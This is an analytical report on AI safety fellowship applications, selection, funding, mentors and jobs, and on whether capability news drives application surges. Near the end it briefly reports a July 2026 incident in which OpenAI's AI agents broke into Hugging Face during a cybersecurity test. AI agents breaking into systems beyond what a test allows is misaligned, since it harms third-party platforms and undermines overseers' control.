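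No program seems to have published the share of its applicants who also applied elsewhere, although some could calculate it. MATS and Astra let candidates use the same coding test score and references for both programs. Four people were mentoring in both when a commenter under *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program* asked whether to apply to one or both. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* uses summer 2026 records that include candidates considered through "AFP", probably the Anthropic Fellows Program.

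Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database that lets programs share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Kairos also hopes to use it for a joint application system. Such a system could show how many people apply across the field, but it would also make each additional application easier, so applications per person would probably rise.

### What seven applications cost

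The blogger yeedrag kept a record of seven applications, most of them for programs starting in late 2025 or 2026.

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | No offer, after one work test |
| CHAI (a research internship at Berkeley) | 3 | No decision yet |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

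The total is about 60 hours, counting the coding test for MATS and Astra only once. MATS and SPAR took half of that time. The first forms for the other five programs took one to three hours each. yeedrag notes that most fellowships ask similar questions, so applicants can mostly reuse their polished answers from MATS and finish the next few applications quickly.

The three offers that season, from SPAR, Astra and ERA, all went to the same person, so adding up the qualified applicants each program found would count that person three times.

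*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is also by someone who applied to seven programs, which were all the fellowships open at the time. Several rejected the applicant before MATS made an offer. These two people account for 14 applications, but they are probably not typical, since both were determined enough to apply everywhere and successful enough to want to write about it.

The same author complains that fellowships often set their deadlines for the same weekend. Candidates then have to drop the less prestigious applications or rush several at once, which makes good people look worse than they are. If programs spread out their deadlines, they might all receive more and better applications from the same people.

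### AI-written applications

MATS ran applicants' answers for its summer 2026 cohort through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-generated. Pangram flagged about half of the answers on technical governance, but only 7 to 12% of the writing samples. Pangram can be wrong, especially about people who write in a second language and use AI to edit their work.

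MATS also compared applicants by their answers to one widely completed question about their reasoning. Streams ranked 9.7% of the applicants whose answer looked human (about 150 people) and 5.1% of those whose answer looked AI-generated (about 22). Excluding everyone with a flagged answer would have cut this group by 22% but also removed about 13% of the people mentors wanted, so an AI-written answer is a poor reason to assume someone is unqualified.

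It's harder to say how many applications exist only because of AI. The usual MATS series grew by 756 between summer 2025 and summer 2026, close to the 772 applicants with a flagged answer. AI could explain all of that growth if none of the 772 would have applied without AI and nobody had used it the year before. Both assumptions are extreme, and MATS doesn't report a detection rate for 2025. Neither MATS nor Pivotal has published an estimate of how many extra applications its shorter form brought in.

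Kairos has still made the clearest statement about quality, which is that strong applications have grown more slowly than the total. SPAR's total rose 150%, from 2,400 to 6,000, so its strong applications grew by somewhere between zero and 150%. For example, if 480 of the earlier applications were strong and that number rose by half, SPAR would now have 720 strong applications, 240 more than before, but their share would have fallen from 20% to 12%. Kairos hasn't published the real numbers, but it planned six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026, and it says the number of highly qualified applicants made them necessary.

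Hiring managers at AI safety organizations have given similarly mixed accounts of their applicants in anonymous interviews. One organization received 670 applications for a single job. One manager routinely found at least 20 people per hiring round who looked ready to advance immediately, while a recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés.

### Are MATS fellows getting better or worse?

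In late 2025, Ryan Kidd wrote that the standard at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought the quality of the median participant had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts. He said that half of the participants at the end of a recent program couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, though they might be better machine learning researchers than their predecessors.

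Kidd answered that mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores had consistently improved, and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

The falling acceptance rate is weak evidence. Habryka argued that as MATS becomes more prestigious, it attracts more people who are good at looking like strong candidates, which also lowers the rate. The rate also falls if the same people apply to more programs. Kidd used the lower of the two rates for summer 2025, which exaggerates the drop.

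Mentor ratings are more relevant. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives them for four cohorts, on a scale of about 1 to 10.

| Cohort | Ratings | Average | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Neither side's account fits these ratings well. When Kidd wrote, only the first three cohorts had finished, and their average had gone up and then back down. Ratings may have improved before summer 2024, but the analysis doesn't go back that far. The ratings also don't show the steady decline Habryka described, and the latest rated cohort has the highest average. MATS calls the ratings stable. Summer 2026, the cohort with by far the most applications, has no ratings yet.

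The ratings also can't show whether fellows' understanding of the risks from AI has declined. Mentors score fellows separately on AI safety knowledge, commitment to the mission, knowledge of their research area and how well they carry out research. But according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in these scores. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments tends to give a high score for safety knowledge too. Mentors also change between cohorts, and those who have come to expect more may score better fellows no higher than earlier ones.

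Kidd and Habryka partly disagree about what makes a good fellow. Kidd accepted that more mentors now care mainly about research skill, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, but saw this as an advantage. Habryka thinks a training program should select people who care deeply about the danger from AI. Fellows may have become better engineers while understanding the risks less well, in which case both would be right by their own standards.

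Someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought quality had probably slipped a little. In their view, the later cohort had fewer people who stood out, but also fewer who were very incompetent. The participant agreed that some recent fellows had hardly thought about existential risk, but believed most were very concerned about it. One explanation in the same discussion was that the early cohorts took people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and there weren't enough of them to fill the larger, later cohorts. By Habryka's standard, the number of qualified applicants may therefore have grown much more slowly than the number of applications.

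### How well does selection predict performance?

Rising coding scores would be good evidence for Kidd if high scorers went on to do better research. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* checked this for the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26. The test predicted admission. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But fellows' scores had almost no relationship with the overall ratings their mentors gave them, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

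In the first two of those cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores even tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33), though the correlation was much weaker in the third. Selection alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily support Habryka's claim. Someone who got in with a mediocre coding score must have impressed the mentors in another way, perhaps through a strong commitment to AI safety. Coding skill and commitment can therefore be negatively correlated among the people admitted even if they are unrelated among applicants.

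The rest of the application doesn't predict ratings well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education, experience and, where available, reviewers' scores. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor ratings. MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, but two of its three figures are higher. All three probably overstate how well applications predict performance, because each comes from only 55 to 67 fellows. In a group of 57, five irrelevant measures would explain about 9% of the variation on average by chance.

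Automated grading hasn't yet been shown to do better than reviewers' scores. MATS applied a simplified version of its summer 2026 grading to earlier applications. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that this version explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 17% for the reviewers' scores MATS used at the time. The simplified version left out most of the detailed scoring, so the comparison is unfair to the new system.

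MATS can only rate the people it admits, who were all fairly strong on paper, so these results don't mean that it might as well choose at random. A score that separates good applicants from hopeless ones may be useless for ranking the good ones. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, which compares application scores with how fellows did later, has the same limitation. In some rounds Yale EA interviewed 37 or 40 people for about 15 places, so it could only observe the upper part of the range. In its spring rounds it admitted most applicants, which should have reduced the problem.

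The scores MATS used for summer 2026 fit this pattern, as they were better at removing weak applicants than at ordering strong ones. MATS reports that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by a stream outscored a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time in the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among those who reached the final stage.

Experienced researchers also find it hard to judge newcomers. *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, an essay from early 2023, argues that applications contain little information and that people who do badly in one research job may do well in another. Its author later compared a senior researcher's first impressions of 60 junior researchers with the senior researcher's later views. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings changed a lot (standard deviation 1.37 points on a ten-point scale). One of the two who turned out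 strongest was initially rated below average.

Even a program's published count of qualified applicants is therefore uncertain. MATS streams ranked 8.6% of the applicants for summer 2026. If the same share of the 6,000 to 9,800 people estimated above met that standard, roughly 500 to 850 people would qualify. The true number could be lower because SPAR, which supplied most of the applications, is aimed at beginners. It could also be higher because MATS mentors probably didn't rank everyone they would have been happy to supervise.

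## What limits the number of places?

The capacity of a fellowship depends on its money, mentors and staff, so the earlier formula for intake expands to:

intake = min(places the money pays for, places the mentors can supervise, places the staff can run, qualified applicants who would accept an offer)

Suppose a fellowship has enough money for 80 places, mentors for 60, and staff for 100, and 70 qualified applicants would accept a place. It can admit only 60 fellows, and doubling its budget would not change that. Recruiting more mentors would let it admit up to ten more, after which it would run out of qualified applicants.

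### Money

In the early years, money clearly limited the number of places. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) raised its support for MATS from $195,000 for the pilot to just over $1 million for the next cohort, places grew from about five to probably 30 within months, at about $35,000 per place. MATS was still short of money in 2023, and AI Safety Camp nearly closed for lack of it in 2024.

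Much more money is available now. Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by one of its staff. Its team for bringing people into the field gave away over $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by team member Asya Bergal, lists MATS, Constellation and BlueDot among the team's biggest grantees. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 per additional fellow, $150 million would pay for about 3,700 extra places at MATS, more than the number of research fellows expected across the field in 2026. But the team also funds career advice, conferences and university groups, so only part of that money could have gone to fellowships.

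In the second half of 2026, Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest published total for any recent grant to a training organization. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists an earlier grant of $886,285, made in October 2024 for work with AI safety groups. The new grant is 56 times as large, although Kairos probably had other funding in between.

SPAR, the largest program Kairos runs, had already quintupled by the time the grant was announced, so most of its growth came before the money could have had much effect. The spring 2027 round will probably be the first planned with the new money from the start. Until then, it will be unclear how quickly a grant of this size adds places.

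The $50 million may also buy fewer places than its size suggests. Kairos hasn't said how many it will add. It wants to spend more on each SPAR project, including on computing, and to start an incubator for new organizations in early 2027. It is also setting up a team with a large budget for short projects that don't fit elsewhere. Salaries will take a fairly small share. Kairos wants 18 employees by the end of 2026. If all of them earned $270,000, the top of its range for senior staff in the San Francisco area, base pay would be $4.9 million a year, about a fifth of the $25 million a year it has to spend.

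Some programs could still use more money than they get. Under the Coefficient Giving post, one commenter listed MATS among five organizations that could put another $10 million to good use. At Kidd's figure, $10 million would pay for about 245 more fellows, over twice the summer 2026 intake. The post's author declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might have a funding gap:

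- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other donors have less to give.
- The extra spending may be useful, but less useful than other grants.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant.
- It may be waiting for a grantmaker with time to look at it.

In the last two cases the money exists, but there aren't enough grantmakers to give it out, so a program can be short of money even when the field has plenty. The post estimates that a new grantmaker would give out more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient Giving makes one hire fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. The post was written to recruit grantmakers, but it also reports that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned.

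### Mentors

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. A major problem for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Money for hiring didn't solve it, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organizations responded by hiring people who needed very little supervision. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of interview impressions, so it can't show how large the shortage is.

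MATS's mentor applications seem to be evidence against a shortage of senior supervisors. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 100% of its mentor applicants in summer 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2025–26 cohort.

Both can be true because mentoring a fellow is a different job from managing staff. A MATS mentor usually keeps a full-time job elsewhere and supervises one or a few fellows for about three months. An employer needs someone who will manage junior staff for years. Many researchers can spare a few hours a week to mentor but don't want to be managers.

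The applicants have probably changed as well. The 100% from summer 2022 covers only about five mentors, whom the organizers may well have already known. MATS is now well known in the field, and mentors get several months of help from a fellow whom MATS pays, which should attract many applicants with less experience. The 27% doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants would have been good mentors.

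At least some of the mentors MATS turns away are good researchers. Kidd thinks two former mentors whom MATS stopped supporting both do important research. A selection committee and feedback from past fellows informed the decision, and one of the two seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. A critic thought MATS had replaced nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment with people working on easier ones. The number of suitable mentors therefore depends partly on which research MATS considers worth doing.

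SPAR tells applicants that its mentors often have more strong candidates than open slots, which suggests that more mentor time would produce more places. But SPAR also nearly tripled its number of projects in a year and says it did so without lowering its standard for mentors, so willing mentors can't have been very scarce during that year.

Programs may also be able to find more mentors or reduce the time each one has to spend. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that many fairly junior researchers would already make good mentors, and that many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they mentored few newcomers. A program can hire research managers to keep projects on track, so that mentors only have to give scientific advice. Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that good research managers needn't be great researchers but are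 particularly difficult to find. Kairos plans to hire some for SPAR to support its newer and less experienced mentors.

### Program staff

Staff numbers did little to limit SPAR's early growth, because mentors choose and supervise the participants. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, and that team had managed a SPAR round with 309 mentees while also supporting university groups. By late summer, Kairos had 12 employees.

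Staff capacity may have been about to limit the number of places at Kairos. With 6,000 applications in a single round, it had to automate much of its screening and operations, and it has decided that each of its main programs now needs its own team. Growing this fast also carries risks. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions, and another advised it to be ready to fire people afterwards.

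A residential program needs more staff per fellow than a remote one, because staff must arrange offices, housing and travel. MATS added a third yearly cohort to expand its capacity. If each cohort took 120 fellows, the number of places would rise from 240 to 360 a year. The third cohort probably makes better use of permanent staff and offices that would otherwise be idle between cohorts, so the additional places may each cost less than the existing ones.

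Finding people to run programs seems harder than finding people to attend them. Kairos and Constellation wrote in April 2026 that research jobs in the field often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs such as program manager or recruiter may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people," they concluded. They were announcing a program to train people for such jobs, but others agree. Bergal thinks many of the people large research and policy organizations are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining programs that bring others into the field.

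Few programs train generalists to build up the field, for example by running fellowships. The Astra fellowship's field-building track had only two fellows in the first half of 2026, one of whom was Żurek. Kairos and Constellation estimated that the existing routes led to just 5 to 10 hires of such generalists a year. With 27 people in the first Generator Residency, the shortage could ease fairly soon if most of them stay.

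Some evidence suggests that employers are partly causing the shortage themselves. Hobbhahn had worried that operations staff for Apollo would be hard to find, but in 2023 found plenty of good people who wanted to get into AI safety. Apollo is a research organization, though, so it may have attracted candidates more easily than a training program would. Some interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* described organizations that would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One experienced professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A fellowship that hires this way could easily miss a whole cohort while it looks for someone to run it.

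### Qualified applicants

Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Most of the policy and governance fellowships Żurek identified had plenty of applications, but at least a few didn't fill their places. The usual view, though, is that programs get many more applicants than they can accept. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an essay updated in September 2026, starts from this premise about fellowships, courses and projects.

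Empty places are the strongest evidence against treating a low acceptance rate as a sign of too few places. Suppose a fellowship has 30 places and takes 24 of its 1,000 applicants. Its acceptance rate by intake is only 2.4%, even though six places are empty. If a donor pays for 30 more places, the fellowship will still take 24 people and leave 36 places empty. When a fellowship leaves places empty and isn't waiting for replacements, its intake shows roughly how many people it wanted, which a full fellowship's intake doesn't.

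This finding, like Żurek's acceptance rates, comes from unpublished research, and it doesn't include the number of programs or empty places. A single vacancy in each cohort would matter little. Some of the vacancies could also come from late withdrawals or poor matches between mentors and applicants. MATS still had 12 unfilled places in May 2026 despite its waiting list.

A program can have empty places even when enough suitable people applied, if it fails to identify them. Żurek suggests that policy fellowships may struggle to find applicants who meet their basic requirements, but also thinks many promising people are being missed. Reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, which makes mistakes more likely. A program that mistakenly rejects good applicants and then leaves places empty would gain more from better selection than from a larger budget.

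SPAR says its mentors look for specific skills and may decline a brilliant applicant whose strengths lie elsewhere. MATS in practice requires some tangible research output, according to The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to its interview with Kidd. Kairos and Constellation believe that each additional researcher now helps less than before, especially outside the top 10%. If they are right, a fellowship shouldn't lower its standard just to fill places.

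The number of qualified applicants depends heavily on that standard. In 2023, Hobbhahn guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as openings. The lower figure roughly covered people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn had no solid method and had just started an organization based on this belief. In an older comment, from when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd also thought that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

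Hobbhahn's two definitions differ mainly in how much help the newcomer needs, so a shortage of qualified applicants can be a shortage of supervision. A mentor who has only one hour a week for guidance will rightly turn down an applicant who would do well with four, and may leave the place empty. The program would record this as a lack of suitable applicants, although a research manager with three spare hours a week would have solved the problem. Teichman's interviews show the same problem among employers, who set very high standards because they have nobody to train new staff.

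Better matching could fill some empty places at almost no cost. Żurek proposes that people who narrowly miss a place at one program go straight to the interview stage at another. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list would be obvious candidates if the empty places elsewhere were in their subjects.

New programs might also reach people who don't apply to the existing ones. *tilmanr's shortform* argues that even a much larger MATS or Astra would miss people who can't relocate, need financial security or don't think the program is meant for people like them. tilmanr admits that nobody knows how many potential contributors the field loses this way, but proposes a range of narrower programs for groups from hackers to historians.

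### Jobs after the fellowship

One objection to tilmanr's proposal, and to any other expansion, is that many people who finish a fellowship will leave the field and lose most of what they learned if there are no paid AI safety jobs for them. Programs can offer more places than there are jobs, but the number of jobs limits how many places are worth offering to people who want a career in the field.

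The best public count of jobs is by Stephen McAleese, who estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations, about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. McAleese's figures imply long-run growth of about 21% a year in technical jobs and 30% in non-technical ones, although the non-technical numbers also fit a straight line well. At those rates, the field would add about 280 jobs in a year, 130 technical and 150 non-technical. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

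The real number of jobs is probably higher because McAleese mostly counted organizations that focus on AI safety, which leaves out many academics and some teams at AI companies. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 full-time technical researchers, not the 10 listed. But the list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Kairos and Constellation put the field at "a few thousand" researchers in April 2026, plus a few hundred people in non-research jobs.

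Growth may also have sped up. McAleese earlier estimated a total of 400 people for 2022. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year, though some of it probably comes from a more complete list. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Current jobs | Growth per year | New jobs per year | Research fellows per new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 (McAleese) | 21% technical, 30% non-technical | 280 | 7 to 9 |
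| 3,000 (assumed from "a few thousand") | 21% | 630 | 3 to 4 |
| 3,000 (assumed) | 40% | 1,200 | About 2 |

Even the most favorable row has about two fellows for every new job. Some jobs will go to people who never did a fellowship, and other jobs will open up when people leave. Many fellows don't need a job immediately, especially students in part-time programs, and some do two fellowships before looking for work. The first row is less alarming than it looks because the 2,000 fellows aren't all looking for work at once.

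Career outcomes vary widely between programs. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. Kairos counted around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, a figure it calls conservative. Its SPAR program alone had 309 mentees in fall 2025, so most Kairos participants have probably not taken such a job yet. A shortage of jobs is therefore a stronger reason not to add thousands of places for beginners than not to expand MATS.

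Kairos now estimates that its best participants will take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. For SPAR, the new estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of participants.

The supply of jobs isn't fixed either. About 10% of those earlier MATS alumni founded AI safety organizations, which then hired other people. If 100 extra fellows start ten organizations and each organization hires five people, that creates 50 jobs besides the founders' own. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion should pay for many more jobs, if Coefficient Giving can find people to lead the projects it wants to fund.

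But the new jobs may not suit the people fellowships train. The organizations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, because AI would do more of the routine work. They expected research judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. These skills are hard to teach in three months, and some employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell even whether someone could work independently.

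Others wanted a much shorter program, a four-week work trial that would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Such a program would offer many more places for the same money. It would also send more people back onto the job market every month, so it only makes sense if employers are ready to hire the ones who do well.

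## Do applications surge after capability news?

Capability news (a release, result or incident that changes what the public believes AI can do) can probably cause a surge in applications, but it doesn't do so reliably. SPAR's jump from 2,400 to 6,000 applications in 2026 was about twice what earlier growth would predict, and Kairos, which runs the program, reports that many people trace their interest in AI safety to recent events. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a much weaker apparent effect. Where counts exist for 2023, applications mostly grew slowly or fell slightly, and the one large rise has several other possible causes.

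### Comparing applications before and after an event

A before-and-after comparison needs an estimate of how many applications a program would have received without the news:

expected applications = last count from the same season × usual growth since then

excess = actual applications ÷ expected applications

If a fellowship had 1,000 applications last summer and usually grows by half each year, it should get about 1,500 this summer. If it gets 2,100, that is 40% more than expected. The comparison should use the same season and a similar number of places in both years, since these affect how many people apply.

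The event must also come early enough before the deadline for people to hear about it and apply. MATS took applications for winter 2023–24 from October 20 to November 17, 2023. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, so that news can have had almost no effect on the number of applications.

Some people respond much later. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated in its late 2023 fundraising announcement that people change their plans one to four years after the year in which they mainly used its services. Someone who first worried about AI because of ChatGPT might take a course in 2023 and apply for a fellowship in 2024. Comparing the months just before and after ChatGPT's release would miss that person.

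### Why a handful of cohorts can't settle it

MATS has comparable counts for five cohorts, from summer 2024 to summer 2026, though the definition may have changed for the last one. Fitting a model with a constant growth rate and a constant gap between summer and winter gives growth by a factor of 1.39 a year, with summer counts about 46% higher than winter ones. The result is very uncertain because the fit uses five numbers to estimate three (the starting level, the growth rate and the seasonal gap), and the 95% range for the annual growth factor is about 1.15 to 1.7.

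Adding one news event to the model would leave a single spare observation. Adding the number of places as well would leave none, and the model would fit the data perfectly whether or not it was true. MATS also changed its form, advertising and stipend during these years, and any of these changes could also have affected application numbers.

Daily sign-ups would be far more informative. Suppose a program's interest form usually gets 20 sign-ups a day. After a major incident, it gets 90, 70 and 50 on the next three days, then returns to 20. That is 150 more than usual, and neither the season nor the number of places can have changed much in three days. If sign-ups then drop to 10 a day for 15 days, the incident only made people sign up sooner.

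Daily counts of full applications are harder to use because many people apply just before the deadline. A program would have to compare each day with the same point in an earlier round, such as ten days before closing. Interest forms that stay open all year avoid this problem, and nearly every program has one, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

Without daily data, researchers could compare programs with different deadlines. Suppose two similar fellowships both usually grow by 30% a year. One closes a week before a major incident and gets 30% more applications than last year. The other closes a month after it and gets 95% more, which is 50% more than its usual growth would predict (1.95 ÷ 1.3 = 1.5). A single pair of programs could mislead, since the second fellowship may have hired a famous mentor, but the same pattern across ten programs on each side of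 the date would be hard to explain without the incident.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023

Few years have had as much prominent news about AI risk as 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On May 30, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction.

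| Round | When people applied | Applications | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2022–23 | Until October 24, 2022 | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp, eighth edition | Mostly before ChatGPT | 219 | −4% on the last open edition |
| MATS, summer 2023 | April 8 to May 7, 2023 | 461 | About 5 times summer 2022 (inferred) |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | October 20 to November 17, 2023 | 429 | −7% on summer 2023 |
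| AI Safety Camp, ninth edition | Around November 2023 | 240 | +10% |
| 80,000 Hours career advice | All of 2023 | 7,949 | +40%, after +158% in 2022 |

The summer 2023 cohort of MATS, then called SERI MATS, is the only one in the table that looks like a surge. The program opened applications less than four weeks after GPT-4 came out and received about five times as many as a year earlier. But summer 2022 was its first round with open applications, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare this with. The program also grew from about 30 places to 60, so applications per place rose by a smaller but still large factor of 2.6, from about three to just under eight.

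The missing applicant count for SERI MATS's winter 2022–23 round would help a great deal in explaining the growth in applications. That round closed on October 24, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the program had already expanded from 5 mentors to a list of 17. If about 400 people applied, most of the growth came before ChatGPT. If only 150 did, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are much more plausible causes.

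More advertising could also explain the 461. MATS promoted the summer round on Twitter, to student groups, and through Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. But while applications were still open, MATS wrote that it had not yet seen a massive influx from Twitter or Miles's channels.

The news doesn't seem to have brought in many mentors either. In a comment under its retrospective on that summer, MATS said that despite a broad call, only about two people offered to mentor beyond the 15 it accepted, which makes roughly 17 in total. For summer 2026 it had 275, according to Kidd. Much of the growth in interest among people able to mentor must therefore have come after the earlier summer.

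MATS then had slightly fewer applicants for winter 2023–24 than for the summer, after six more months of AI news. The second letter had come out in May, and world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit while applications were open. Winter cohorts usually draw fewer applicants, so the drop doesn't show that the news had no effect. If the growth and seasonal gap of the later cohorts also applied in 2023, MATS should have expected about 370 applications that winter. It received 429, which is 16% more.

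MATS also cut the stipend for the winter round from $40 an hour to $30, because 85% of the former participants it surveyed would have accepted the lower amount. If the cut kept the other 15% of potential applicants away, about 505 people would have applied at the old rate, 10% more than in the summer. Constellation was also starting the Astra Fellowship at the same time, for some of the same people. Correcting for any one of these factors would be enough to turn the fall into a rise.

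AI Safety Camp's ninth edition is a better example of news having little effect. Applications rose by only 10%, even though the camp had nearly twice as many teams.

### Career advice grew faster before ChatGPT

Anyone can apply for a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser at any time of year, so deadlines don't distort the application counts, which 80,000 Hours publishes by year.

| Year | Applications for advice | Growth | Calls held |
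|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | – | 284 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 2.4 times | 831 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 2.6 times | 1,423 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1.4 times | 1,507 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1.2 times | 1,317 |

Applications grew fastest in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. Growth slowed sharply in 2023, when applications rose by about 2,300, compared with about 3,500 the year before.

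Some of the 40% growth in 2023 may have happened during 2022. A comment under *Estimating EA growth rates*, a memo about effective altruism (the movement in which 80,000 Hours began), points out that a measure can stop growing in January and still show growth for the year. Suppose applications to 80,000 Hours climbed steadily from about 280 a month in January 2022 to 660 in December, then stayed there. The totals for 2022 and 2023 would almost exactly match the published ones, with no growth after ChatGPT. Monthly counts would show whether this happened.

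Marketing explains the pattern at least as well as AI news does. 80,000 Hours said in late 2023 that changes in its marketing budget were the best predictor of changes in the time people spent on its website. It increased that budget substantially in 2022 but not by much in 2023. It also noticed diminishing returns from encouraging more people to apply for advice. The publication of *What We Owe the Future*, a widely promoted book by the philosopher William MacAskill, probably added to interest in 2022.

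In 2023, new subscriptions to the 80,000 Hours newsletter rose by 212% in the month after the organization launched a new edition of its career guide. Someone looking for the effect of AI news in a chart of monthly sign-ups could easily mistake this jump for a response to GPT-4 or one of the letters.

These figures don't rule out an effect from ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours covered many problems besides AI, including pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't publish the share of applicants who were interested in AI. That share could have doubled in 2023 while interest in the other subjects fell. The number of calls doesn't measure demand, because it depends mostly on the number of advisers.

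### FTX collapsed in the same month

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the largest donors to AI safety, went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the money for training people disappeared shortly before public interest in AI grew, so a comparison of application numbers before and after November 2022 reflects both changes.

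Kidd told Haimes, who hosts the podcast Into AI Safety, that people called the months before the collapse the "Summer of Love" because everyone was getting their projects funded. He said many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area for the summer, but very few of them got jobs. He thinks MATS is one of the few projects from that period to survive. Comparisons between 2023 and 2022 therefore use a baseline year when funding was unusually generous.

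MATS never took money from FTX, but it was still short of funding in 2023, when other funders had to cover more of the field. Its intake hardly changed, from 60 fellows in the summer to 63 in the winter. MATS estimated that cutting the stipend let it take about 18 more people in the winter, so without the cut it would have had room for only about 45. It also described the applicants it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented. Because funding limited intake, intake was a poor measure of how interest changed after ChatGPT's release.

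Applications are a better measure, but the FTX collapse probably affected them too. Effective altruism groups had introduced many people to AI safety, and the scandal damaged the groups' reputation. The commenter on the growth memo thought many of effective altruism's numbers had grown in 2022, then flattened or declined in 2023. If FTX put off some of the usual applicants while ChatGPT brought in new ones, the total could have stayed flat even if both effects were large.

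FTX's collapse could also have increased applications. Someone who would have received a personal research grant in summer 2022 may have needed a fellowship a year later. So it is unclear whether the collapse raised or lowered fellowship applications overall.

Comparing groups of applicants could separate the effects of FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release. The collapse should have mattered most to people who already knew effective altruism, while ChatGPT should have brought in people who didn't. Many programs ask applicants how they heard about them. If MATS or AI Safety Camp still has those answers, it could check whether applications from people outside the movement jumped in early 2023.

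The largest departure from trend at MATS came later, in summer 2024, when it received 1,184 applications. Growth of 1.39 times a year from the 461 it received in summer 2023 would have produced about 640. The excess could be a delayed effect of ChatGPT on people who had spent a year learning about the field, but the counts are equally consistent with an easier application process.

### When did the 2026 surge begin?

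Kairos reports that many people say they became interested in AI safety because of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

| Round | Applications closed | Before or after the July break-in | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2026 | January 14 | Before | 2,400 |
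| MATS, summer 2026 | January 18 | Before | 2,210 |
| Pivotal, June–August 2026 | May 3 | Before | About 800 (inferred) |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | June 7 | Before | – |
| SPAR, fall 2026 | – | Probably after | 6,000 |
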